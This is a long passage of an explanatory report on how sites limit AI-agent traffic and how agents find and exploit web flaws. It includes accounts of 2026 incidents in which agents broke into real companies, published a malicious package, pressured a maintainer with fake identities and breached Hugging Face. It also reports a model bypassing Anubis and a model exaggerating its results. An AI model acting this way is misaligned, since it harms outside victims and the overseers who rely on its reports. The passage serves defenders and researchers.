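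A verified agent proves which operator runs it, usually by signing its requests. If the site gives that operator a single rate limit, one heavy user can use it up for all the operator's other users, so the site also needs a smaller limit per user or account.

Wikimedia now combines several keys to limit clients. It began limiting API requests by identity in March 2026, when about a third of them were unidentified, according to Wikimedia's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* lists hourly limits of 500 requests for a client known only by its IP address, 1,000 for a browser without a login and 10,000 for an authenticated bot. Bots approved by a wiki's community get far more. Honest operators therefore have a reason to identify themselves, but someone with 10,000 IP addresses could still send nearly 1,400 requests a second at the lowest limit.

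Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications, found that some users were sending large volumes of complex requests from several IP addresses. It now also limits requests by the email address that users supply (Crossref, *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026). It does not validate these email addresses in advance, so users could invent more, but it may block users who repeatedly give invalid ones.

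Stricter limits can also affect legitimate services. In January 2026, Wikimedia's servers refused login requests from the Wiki Education Dashboard, a tool for courses in which students edit Wikipedia. In Wikimedia's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* (2026), an engineer attributed the problem to the tool's failure to identify itself in the required format. A commenter on Corbet's article who helps sites deal with scrapers recommends slowing suspicious clients instead of blocking them. A legitimate client flagged by mistake is then harmed less, and a scraper's operator can't easily tell a deliberate delay from a busy server.

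### Limits by cost

A bucket that removes one token per request treats a cached photograph and a heavy database search alike. *Handling Overload*, an O'Reilly chapter on how Google runs its services, reports that Google's engineers found requests per second was often a poor measure of capacity and set quotas in processor time instead. In the chapter's example, a service with 10,000 processors lets Gmail use up to 4,000 processor-seconds each second.

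A server doesn't know exactly how much work a request will take until it has done the work, but it can make an estimate from the request itself. GraphQL, a language for API queries, lets a client request nested data all at once. A query for 100 customers, the last 50 orders of each and the 10 items in each order covers 100 + 5,000 + 50,000 = 55,100 records. The server can use a complexity score to count those records against the client's limit before the database starts work. GitHub gives users 5,000 points an hour for GraphQL queries, according to *API Rate Limiting Best Practices*. Crossref uses a simpler estimate. Anonymous users may look up five single records a second, but they may send only one list query a second.

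The server can also stop a query that runs too long. In the earlier example, a server received 50 quick requests and one 0.4-second query each second, and the mean wait was 825 milliseconds. Stopping every query after 0.1 seconds would reduce that wait to about 19 milliseconds. The sender of the slow query would get an error, so a site with legitimate heavy users needs to offer them a separate queue or a bulk file.

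A third approach limits how many requests a client may have in progress at once. If the limit is 20, a client can complete 2,000 requests a second when each takes 10 milliseconds, but only 50 a second when each takes 0.4 seconds. Slower requests are therefore held to a lower rate, without anyone having to estimate how much work each one takes. Tarjan reports that this limit completely solved Stripe's problem of users overloading its most resource-intensive functions.

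In its robot policy, Wikimedia asks clients to wait five seconds after any request that takes more than one second. A client that sends two-second requests would keep the server busy for two seconds in every seven. With 30-second requests, the share rises to 30 seconds in every 35, so the rule protects a server poorly unless the server also limits how long a request can run. The rule also works only if clients follow it.

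### What a busy server should drop first

Even if every client stays within its limit, their combined load can exceed what the server can handle. The server then has to refuse some requests, which is called load shedding. The owner should decide in advance which requests to refuse first.

Stripe always reserves part of its capacity for critical requests, such as creating a charge. If a machine still falls behind, it drops test traffic first, then requests that only read data, then those that change data, and critical requests last. The machine drops and readmits traffic slowly, because readmitting it all at once can overload it again. An online shop might first drop crawlers' requests for uncached pages, then search suggestions and searches with many filters, and protect logins and payments for as long as possible.

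Google labels internal requests with one of four levels of importance, and any requests they trigger inherit the label. Such labels might have limited the damage in the Wikidata outage of May 2026, when the database rejected requests from Wikimedia's own updating program along with everyone else's.

Before an overloaded server refuses any requests, it can switch to answers that take less work to produce. Google Search, for example, searches a smaller part of its index when overloaded, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. The same guide suggests sending errors to a consistent set of clients. Suppose a purchase in an online shop takes ten requests and the server refuses 20% of requests at random. If nobody retries, about 11% of shoppers (0.8¹⁰) can finish. If the server instead refuses all requests from the same 20% of shoppers, the other 80% can finish.

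Refusing a request also uses computing power, for a simple lookup sometimes almost as much as answering it, so a server can become overloaded just by refusing requests. Google's internal clients therefore limit their own retries. They try a request at most three times, but this rule alone could still let the load on a failing service nearly triple. A second rule keeps retries below 10% of a client's requests, which limits the load to about 1.1 times its normal level. Agent operators could build in the same rules, though attackers would ignore them. A similar cap in VS Code would probably have shortened GitHub's August outage.

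### Proof of work

Proof of work makes a client spend computing time before it gets access. Anubis, a free program that sits in front of a website, uses it against scrapers. Its developer, Iaso, in *docs/design*, explains how it works:

1. Anubis sends the browser a challenge, a string derived from details such as the visitor's IP address, browser name and language, and the current week.
2. The browser adds a number to the string and calculates the SHA-256 hash of the result. A hash is a fixed-length code that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.
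3. If the hash does not begin with d zeros in hexadecimal notation, the browser tries the next number.
4. When it succeeds, it sends the number to Anubis, which checks it with a single hash and lets the visitor in.

Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so a hash begins with d zeros with probability 1/16ᵈ, and the browser needs 16ᵈ attempts on average. The first two time columns below assume a browser that calculates a million hashes a second and a device ten times slower. The last uses an estimate of 50 million a second for a program outside the browser, from Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*

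| Zeros (d) | Average attempts | Browser | Slow device | Separate program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.07 s | 0.7 s | 1.3 ms |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 1.0 s | 10 s | 21 ms |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 17 s | 168 s | 0.34 s |

These are averages, and about one visitor in twenty needs more than three times as long. Page loading adds further delay.

### Whether Anubis makes scraping expensive

Anubis sets its puzzle difficulty to 4 by default, and solving a puzzle gives access for seven days. The security researcher Ormandy, in *Anubis*, estimated the computing time needed to get into every site that used the tool. He took the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a stand-in for the number of sites and measured about two million hashes a second on a small, free cloud machine. At that speed, solving one puzzle for every site would take about six minutes in total. That is a negligible amount of computing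 for an AI company, but a person with an old phone has to wait at every new site.

Zakaria was using a language model for Linux programming when Anubis, which makes browsers solve a puzzle before they can open a page, blocked it from reading a mailing list. The model then wrote a tool that solved the puzzle outside the browser. Zakaria calls Anubis a "regressive tax" because scrapers can store and reuse the cookie that proves they solved the puzzle. He estimates that if people solved ten million puzzles a day and waited two seconds for each, they would spend about 230 years waiting every year. People whose browsers don't run JavaScript cannot get in.

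Defenders of Anubis reply that Ormandy assumed one puzzle per site. NobodyNada, a commenter on Hacker News, points out that access is tied to the visitor's IP address, so a scraper that keeps changing addresses has to keep solving puzzles. If it stays at one address, an ordinary rate limit can control it. Symbiote, another commenter, had just seen more than a million requests to one site from over 500,000 addresses. That scraper would have needed over 500,000 solutions, each used for only about two pages.

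This is a good answer to the claim that scrapers need only one solution per site, but the computation required is still tiny. Computing 500,000 solutions takes about 4.3 hours on one small machine at the speed Ormandy measured, or 11 minutes at the speed Zakaria estimated. The scraper's operator probably pays much more to rent the addresses. In the Hacker News discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, the commenter tptacek explains why proof of work suits other problems better. Someone guessing passwords must make millions of wrong guesses for each correct one, and so must do far more computation than the legitimate user, whereas a scraper gets a useful page for nearly every puzzle it solves.

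Raising the difficulty hurts people sooner than it hurts scrapers. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of the Linux site kernel.org, wrote in a post that there is evidence bots now solve difficulty 5, but that at difficulty 6 only "extremely patient people" could use the site. Someone who replied to the post said they had once waited more than three minutes for access on a ThinkPad laptop.

Anubis can still reduce load by stopping simple scrapers that don't run JavaScript, until their developers adapt them. Iaso calls it a "good enough" placeholder while work continues on recognising automated browsers by their traits. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) recommends it only alongside stronger methods, because bots can solve the puzzle in a full browser or send it to another machine.

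Researchers have proposed more demanding puzzles. *NGCaptcha* (2025) combines an image test with a computing puzzle that takes a browser one to two seconds, and claims that 100,000 solutions would require several days of computing. At that speed, one browser would need 28 to 56 hours. If a separate program could solve the puzzles 100 times faster, as Zakaria estimates for Anubis, it would need about half an hour or less. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) replaces hashing with reasoning puzzles, which are meant to make an agent pay for a model run. But *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a client can use a model to pass one check and then send many scripted requests. More frequent checks would prevent this but would also burden agents doing ordinary tasks.

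### Caches, bulk downloads and paid access

Site owners can also reduce the work their servers do for each request from an agent. The digital-rights group EFF recommends caching pages and converting them to static files, so that the server doesn't query its database for each visit. Static files are particularly useful against crawlers, because a site can prepare copies of all its pages in advance, including the rarely visited ones that a cache lacks. However, the prices and stock levels shown may be out of date.

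A bulk download replaces millions of page requests with one large file. It suits a company collecting training data, which can usually accept a copy that is a few days old. But Wikimedia has long published its data in bulk and still receives heavy scraping, perhaps because a general-purpose crawler is easier to run than a separate import for each site. Limiting page requests gives scraper operators a reason to use the bulk download instead.

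Charging for access can also limit how much load one client causes. Wikimedia sends high-volume commercial users to its Enterprise APIs, and offers free access to community and research projects on request. Cloudflare's pay per crawl, introduced as a private trial in July 2025, charges for individual pages. When a crawler requests a priced page, Cloudflare returns status code 402, "Payment Required", with the price. The crawler can then agree to pay by repeating the request with an additional header.

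A fee can deter crawlers much more strongly than a hash puzzle can. At a tenth of a cent per page, a million pages would cost a crawler's operator $1,000, while a million default Anubis puzzles would take less than nine hours on Ormandy's free machine. The fee also helps pay for the servers. But a site can charge only the crawlers it recognises, and a scraper can avoid the fee by posing as a reader on a household connection. Paid access therefore works only if the site can also detect or slow down scrapers that avoid paying.

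### Filters that learn normal traffic

A fixed limit that suits a quiet night may be too low for a busy afternoon. Adaptive DDoS filters learn a site's usual traffic and react when it changes. Hosain and colleagues give a simple version. If rₜ is the current request rate, the filter updates its average mₜ and calculates a score zₜ:

mₜ = αrₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁

zₜ = (rₜ − mₜ) / σₜ

Here α sets how quickly the average follows new traffic, and σₜ measures the normal variation. The filter raises an alarm when zₜ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the average is 100 requests a second, σₜ is 10, α is 0.1 and the threshold is 4. A jump to 200 requests a second raises the average to 110 and gives a score of 9, which triggers an alarm. But if an attacker raises the rate by just one request a second at each measurement, the average trails the true rate by about nine requests a second and the score stays below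 1. After 100 measurements the traffic has doubled without an alarm. Hosain and colleagues suggest pairing the score with a second test, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time.

Commercial filters track more than the total rate. Akamai says its Behavioral DDoS Engine builds a baseline from two weeks of cleaned traffic and compares details such as visitors' countries and how their software sets up encrypted connections. Customers choose one of three sensitivity levels, from the strictest, which reacts to slight changes, to the most lenient, which tolerates large swings.

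Such a filter has trouble telling a viral event from an attack because both bring a sudden crowd of new visitors to a single page. A two-week baseline would contain nothing like an annual ticket sale. AI assistants may make the problem worse. If thousands of people ask an assistant about the same news story, the site may receive a burst of nearly identical requests from a few addresses belonging to the assistant's operator, which looks more like an attack than a human crowd does.

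Akamai's two case studies are both attacks, so they don't show whether its engine can tell attacks from viral events, as Akamai claims. In one, a ticketing site for the Paris Olympics received 1.4 billion requests from more than 7,000 addresses, and Akamai reports that the engine detected and mitigated 99.95% of the attack. That is an average of up to 200,000 requests per address, which is much easier to spot than the two or three per address each week that Corbet saw. Akamai used the strictest setting and does not say how many genuine ticket buyers the engine blocked.

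There is little independent evidence. Hosain and colleagues' survey concludes that machine learning at the CDN speeds up detection, but says that standardised benchmarks are scarce. Its comparison of products scores their features, not their performance under attack. A useful test would replay both attacks and real surges in popularity, and count the people turned away as well as the malicious requests stopped. Until such results exist, a shop expecting a big sale would do better to prepare static pages and an order for shedding load, because these protect the server whether or not the traffic is genuine.

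## How agents find and exploit flaws in web applications and APIs

Rate limits and load shedding protect a server from too many requests, but a break-in may take only a few. If a flaw lets a visitor read a shop's customer database, even one request an hour can do serious damage. AI agents have become good at finding such flaws. During tests in 2026, agents from several developers broke into real companies that nobody had meant them to attack.

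### Three kinds of flaw

Injection flaws arise when a program mixes text from outside with its own commands. Suppose a shop's search function pastes a visitor's words into a database query. A visitor can type text that the database reads as part of the query, and receive customers' records instead of search results. This is SQL injection, named after the language that many databases use. Developers can prevent it by sending the query and the visitor's words to the database separately, so that the database never treats the words as commands. Cross-site scripting is a related flaw that harms other visitors. If a shop displays product reviews without neutralising the code in them, code hidden in one review runs in the browser of everyone who reads it.

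Another common mistake is failing to check who may see an individual record. Suppose a customer opens invoice 1041, and the number appears in the page's address. The server checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to them. The customer can change the number to 1042 and see a stranger's invoice. APIs are especially prone to this flaw because their developers may assume that the official app will only request records the user is allowed to see. Each request looks harmless because it is well formed and comes from a logged-in user.

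In server-side request forgery, a visitor tricks the server into fetching an address that the visitor can't reach. Many applications fetch addresses that users supply, for example to show a preview of a link. The server is often inside a company's network, where it can reach internal administration pages or the service that gives cloud servers their passwords. If it fetches whatever address it receives, it may give those pages or passwords to an outsider. The ChatGPT flaw described earlier was similar, but it let outsiders use OpenAI's crawler to burden other sites rather than to read OpenAI's own pages.

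### The discovery cycle

Human testers and agents look for these flaws in much the same way. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, summarise the work as scanning, choosing a target, probing it, exploiting it and starting again. With the invoice flaw, an agent might proceed as follows:

1. It maps the application by following links, reading the code that the site sends to browsers, and listing each API function with the data it accepts.
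2. It notices that invoices have consecutive numbers, and guesses that the server may not check who owns them.
3. It logs in to two test accounts and uses the second to request an invoice from the first.
4. It reads the response. If the server refuses, the agent drops the guess or tries a related function. An error message may reveal which database the shop runs, and so suggest a different flaw.
5. It combines what it has found. An invoice might contain an employee's email address, and a forgotten test page might reveal a password that works for that employee's account.

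A conventional scanner sends a list of prepared probes and compares the responses with known patterns. It is fast and cheap, and it reliably recognises outdated software or a typical database error. But it can't recognise that an invoice should be private, because that requires understanding what an invoice is. An agent can work this out from the page, write a short program to test whether the application keeps the invoice private, and change its plan when the result is unexpected.

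Lin and colleagues saw this flexibility in ARTEMIS, an agent system they built. Six of ten professional testers found a flaw in the web page that controlled one server. An older server had the same flaw, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the page, and the testers gave up. ARTEMIS got in by using a command-line tool that ignored the encryption problem.

An agent's extra abilities require money and time. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $291 for 16 hours, about $18 an hour. Someone also has to check its reports. In one case it reported a successful login because the server had answered "200 OK", the standard code for success, but the server had only returned the login page. Testing can also harm the application. Lin and colleagues warn that large scans can slow a service as a DDoS attack does, and that tests for SQL injection can change or delete data.

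### Results on benchmarks and against professionals

*CVE-Bench* (2025) was an early test of agents on web applications. It contains 40 real flaws from the US government's vulnerability database, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity, and each task runs a vulnerable application in an isolated environment. In one version the agent receives a description of the flaw, and in the other it has to find the flaw itself. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best scores in March 2025 as 12.5% with a description and 10% without. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Agents therefore went from solving few of the tasks to solving most of them in under a year, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI's result covered only 34 of the 40 tasks and auditors had meanwhile found faults in the original scoring.

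In a benchmark, the application runs alone in a container, and the agent is told that it has a flaw. Lin and colleagues used a more realistic target, a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws, and compared their results with those from the first ten hours of two runs of an agent called ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS has a supervising model that plans the work, sub-agents that pursue several leads at once, and a separate module that tries to reproduce each finding before reporting it.

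Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Testers who showed that a flaw existed without exploiting it earned fewer points for difficulty.

| Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
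| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The more expensive version of ARTEMIS, at $59 an hour, came second overall. The cheaper version scored well above Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, even though both used the same model, so the software around the model accounted for much of the difference. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes.

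Ten professionals are too few for a reliable ranking. They also had less time than the one or two weeks such tests usually take. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

A follow-up experiment tested ARTEMIS on flaws that people had found and it had missed. One was an SQL injection flaw in a university web application. The GPT-5 version could exploit the flaw, but it found it only when the researchers gave it their most detailed hint. When they gave it only the machine's name, it reported three other problems and moved on.

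The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), published in June, found that most agents did much better on web tasks when they were given the addresses of the vulnerable pages, so finding those pages was a major bottleneck. Some agents also found flaws that the benchmark's designers hadn't known about. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, discovered a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's developers) in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. The flaw let an attacker write arbitrary files.

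*ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn known flaws in many kinds of software, not just web applications, into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, out of 898 by OpenAI's count. Each task hides a secret text, the "flag", which the agent should obtain by exploiting one particular flaw. The agents also had a habit, which mattered later in the year, of getting the flag by some other route. Mythos Preview got another 69 flags this way, and GPT-5.5 about 90.

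### Anthropic's four incidents

In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a flag. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during such challenges. On September 9, it added a fourth incident, from January. The testing company Irregular had built all four exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected by mistake.

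| Model | What it reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Systems of outside organisations | Few details published |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including a database with several hundred rows of production data | Took credentials and user data, deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious package, then a security company's database | Took the security company's credentials |
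| Internal research model | One company's web application and cloud account | Unauthorised access, which the model ended itself |

The methods were mostly simple. Opus 4.7 and the research model exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords and API functions that required no login. The research model also used SQL injection, and it scanned about 9,000 targets until it found an application with a debugging page that displayed credentials. Mythos 5 attacked less directly, by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software. It did this because a document in the exercise mentioned a package of that name that did not exist. The malicious package was online for about an hour.

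In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew much of this explanation. It concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

Anthropic got part of its evidence by replaying the incidents from intermediate points with altered information. Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped on its own in the original run but carried on in most replays, so it may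 have stopped by chance.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models' behaviour may partly reflect a correct judgement that they were in a simulation, so it is uncertain how often they would attack a real system.

For site owners, the most worrying detail may be that the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

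### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models had to solve challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

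In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI attributes the agents' misbehaviour to a combination of their persistence, very hard tasks and its own test design. Some instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within its limits, and none told the agents to leave outsiders alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

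### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the most extensive intrusion, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym tasks in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions.

The attack shows how an agent can combine exposed credentials with software flaws. According to OpenAI, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Agents used accounts like these to upload datasets designed to exploit flaws in Hugging Face's servers, which processed the datasets automatically. One flaw made a server return its own confidential files. Another, an injection flaw, let text in a dataset's configuration run as a command. The agents then collected more credentials from the servers and used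 them to enter other parts of the network. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines.

The agents ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, including test material, to public pages. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13.

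OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to agents that tried to cheat, rarely gave up, and adopted goals from one another through an improvised message board. 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had their flags but kept looking for the intended solutions, because they had read that the public version of the test also checks how an agent obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

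Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on July 20.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes other agents that appear to be OpenAI's and that reused exposed API keys to query an FBI site for public crime statistics. The failed attempts to fetch data through Wikimedia's tools, described earlier, also involved OpenAI's agents. Outside researchers believe the group Nolan describes was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because it had permission to use the web.

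### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have published much less about their incidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during another of Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises. The fictional targets had the names of real companies. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found working credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, told reporters that the model had thought the sites were part of the test. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* quotes her as saying that the model stopped in all three cases. Google's statement mentions no damage.

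Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. Irregular said it was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, and Irregular denied that it involved "a sophisticated cyber action", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). According to a machine-written summary in an OECD database, the model also altered the company's systems, but Meta's statements neither confirm this nor rule it out. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

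### Attackers who direct agents

In all of these incidents, the agents went beyond the task they were given in a legitimate test. Criminals and spies can also order an agent to break in. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Its members told Claude they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests.

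Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, including mapping networks, testing flaws and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims, much as Lin and colleagues had to check ARTEMIS's. Anthropic published no code samples or network traces from the campaign, so outsiders cannot easily verify its estimate.

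A site's logs may look the same whether an agent's attack came from a careless test or from a spy, but the two have to be prevented differently. A developer can fix a careless test by isolating it and stating clearly which systems are off limits. A spy would ignore such instructions, so the site needs defences that work whatever the agent was told to do.

### Testing before release

A site owner can run the same discovery cycle before attackers do. An agent attacks a copy of the application with made-up customer data before each release, so a successful injection test can't delete real orders. The agent gets at least two test accounts so that it can check whether one can read the other's records. The owner should also give it a full list of pages and API functions, since *AgentCyberRange* found that agents do much better when they know where to look.

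At $18 an hour, a ten-hour run like that of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS costs about $180, so a small company could afford one for every major release. But five of that version's eleven reports were wrong. If a developer needed an hour to check each report, confirming the six real flaws would take eleven hours and probably cost more than the run. Requiring the agent to demonstrate each flaw on a copy of the application would remove many false reports.

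The 2026 incidents also suggest that the owner should block the agent's access to other networks, list the systems it may attack, and tell it that giving up is acceptable. Lin and colleagues had a person watch every agent and stop it if necessary, and they saw no activity outside the permitted network.

Site owners can find many of the weaknesses in those incidents without sophisticated testing. In an afternoon, they can check for default passwords, exposed debugging pages and API functions that don't require a login. Fixing these flaws would have stopped several of the agents, or at least made their attacks harder.

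### Patches and temporary firewall rules

After someone finds a flaw, the software's developer has to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. On July 6, OpenAI reported to JFrog the first of the flaws its agents had found in Artifactory, a JFrog program that companies use to distribute software packages. By July 28, the notes for a new version of Artifactory listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026). Companies that had not installed the new version were still exposed, and anyone could now read that the flaws existed.

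A web application firewall (WAF) can protect a site in the meantime. It stands in front of the application, often in the CDN, and compares each request with a set of rules before passing it on. If a shop learns that its invoice export has an injection flaw, it can use a temporary rule as follows:

1. The owner identifies which field of which request triggers the flaw, and what that field normally contains. In this case it should hold only an invoice number.
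2. The owner writes a rule that rejects requests with anything other than digits in that field.
3. The firewall first runs the rule without blocking anyone, as Stripe does with new rate limiters. In an emergency, this step may last only minutes.
4. The firewall enforces the rule until developers have repaired the program and tested the repair.

A rule that describes valid input works better against agents than a list of known attacks. An agent that reads each rejection can keep rephrasing its attack to get past the list, but a field that accepts only digits will reject every version. Strict rules are harder to write for a search box or a product review, where almost any text can be legitimate.

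Firewall rules protect against some flaws better than others. A request for a stranger's invoice contains a valid invoice number, and the firewall normally has no record of who owns the invoice. The site's owner may have to switch off the invoice page until developers add the missing check. For server-side request forgery, a rule can reject internal addresses, but an outside address may redirect the server to an internal one, so it is safer to restrict which addresses the server can contact. A firewall would probably also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents uploaded datasets as any user might and the harmful commands ran later, during processing.

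### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

OpenAI argues that capable models help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Defenders have the advantage of holding the source code and a list of every API function, and they can test a program before an attacker can reach it. One developer's repair can also protect thousands of sites at once, as with Artifactory.

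Some defenders have had better models too. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview while the public had none. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. But the same study cites an AISI finding that leading Chinese models are only four to seven months behind American ones on cybersecurity tasks. A lead that short helps only organisations that can find and repair their flaws in that time.

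Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to repair them all. Attackers can also tolerate errors more easily, because a failed attack wastes little more than the price of the model run, whereas a false report takes up an hour of a defender's time. And attackers don't have to obey a provider's rules. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which let them finish in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. AI had also helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI. Such access would also make capable models easier for attackers to obtain.

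A site is exposed to a publicly known flaw from the time a working attack appears until the site installs the patch, or not at all if the patch comes first. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days after a flaw became public to build a working attack, and a site took 30 days to install the patch. The site was exposed for 10 days. If agents cut the attackers' time to one day, the site has to patch within 11 days to keep its exposure at 10. If it still takes 30 days, it is exposed for 29. A good temporary rule that blocks the attack can protect the site within a few hours, but someone has to be available to write it.

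Large companies with their own security engineers therefore probably gain more from agents than their attackers do, at least for software they can repair themselves. Small sites are likely to lose. If a shop runs an old plug-in whose developer has stopped releasing updates, an agent that finds a flaw in it is of little use to the shop, while an attacker's agent can try the same flaw on every shop that still uses the plug-in. No count of break-ins yet confirms that large companies gain and small sites lose. Victims in the cases Anthropic described failed to notice intrusions, which suggests that any such count would be too low.

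## How agents take data through functions that work as designed

Attackers can steal data from an online shop even after it has fixed every flaw its testers found. The shop needs a search function, a login page, a basket and a way for staff to look up customers, and attackers can misuse each of these while it works as designed. Security engineers call this business-logic abuse because the attacker follows the application's rules to a result its owner never intended.

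### Scraping, stolen passwords and held stock

Bulk scraping copies a whole database from pages that anyone may read. The scraper opens a category list, visits each product page, extracts the price and stock level, and moves on to the next category. A shop with 50,000 products shows its prices to any shopper, but a rival that copies all of them every day can undercut the whole range. One request every 1.7 seconds is enough for a full daily copy, and would add little load to most servers. Redesigning the pages no longer stops a scraper for long if it uses a language model to read them.

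Some companies scrape websites for other companies. Reddit is suing one of them, Oxylabs, alleging that it scraped data for the AI company Perplexity. Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that a New York federal judge largely refused to dismiss the claims. The judge saw no reason to excuse Oxylabs just because it also offers its service for legitimate purposes or is based in Lithuania.

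Credential stuffing exploits people who use the same password on several sites. The attacker takes a list of stolen usernames and passwords and tries each pair once on another site's login page. If the list has a million pairs and 0.5% of them work, the attacker gets into 5,000 accounts. A rule that locks an account after five wrong passwords has no effect, because the attacker tries each account only once. If the attacker spreads the attempts over 10,000 IP addresses, each address makes only 100. The site's operator can look for a jump in the total number of failed logins, or require a second proof of identity, such as a code from the customer's phone. The code makes a stolen password much less useful, but it also slows every legitimate login.

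Hoarding exploits the short time a site reserves goods while a customer pays. Suppose a concert has 500 seats, and the ticket site holds up to four of them in a basket for ten minutes. A bot can hold every seat with 125 baskets. To renew them all every ten minutes, it needs 750 requests an hour, or about one every five seconds. Its owner can offer the seats for resale at a higher price and pay only for those that sell. The site could shorten the hold to three minutes, but then some customers who type slowly would lose their seats.

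### Reading every customer record with a valid key

Suppose a shop has 200,000 customers and gives an API key to the contractor that runs its telephone support. Any customer might call, so the key has to give access to every customer's record. This server therefore isn't missing a permission check, unlike the one in the earlier invoice example. It does limit the key to one request a second.

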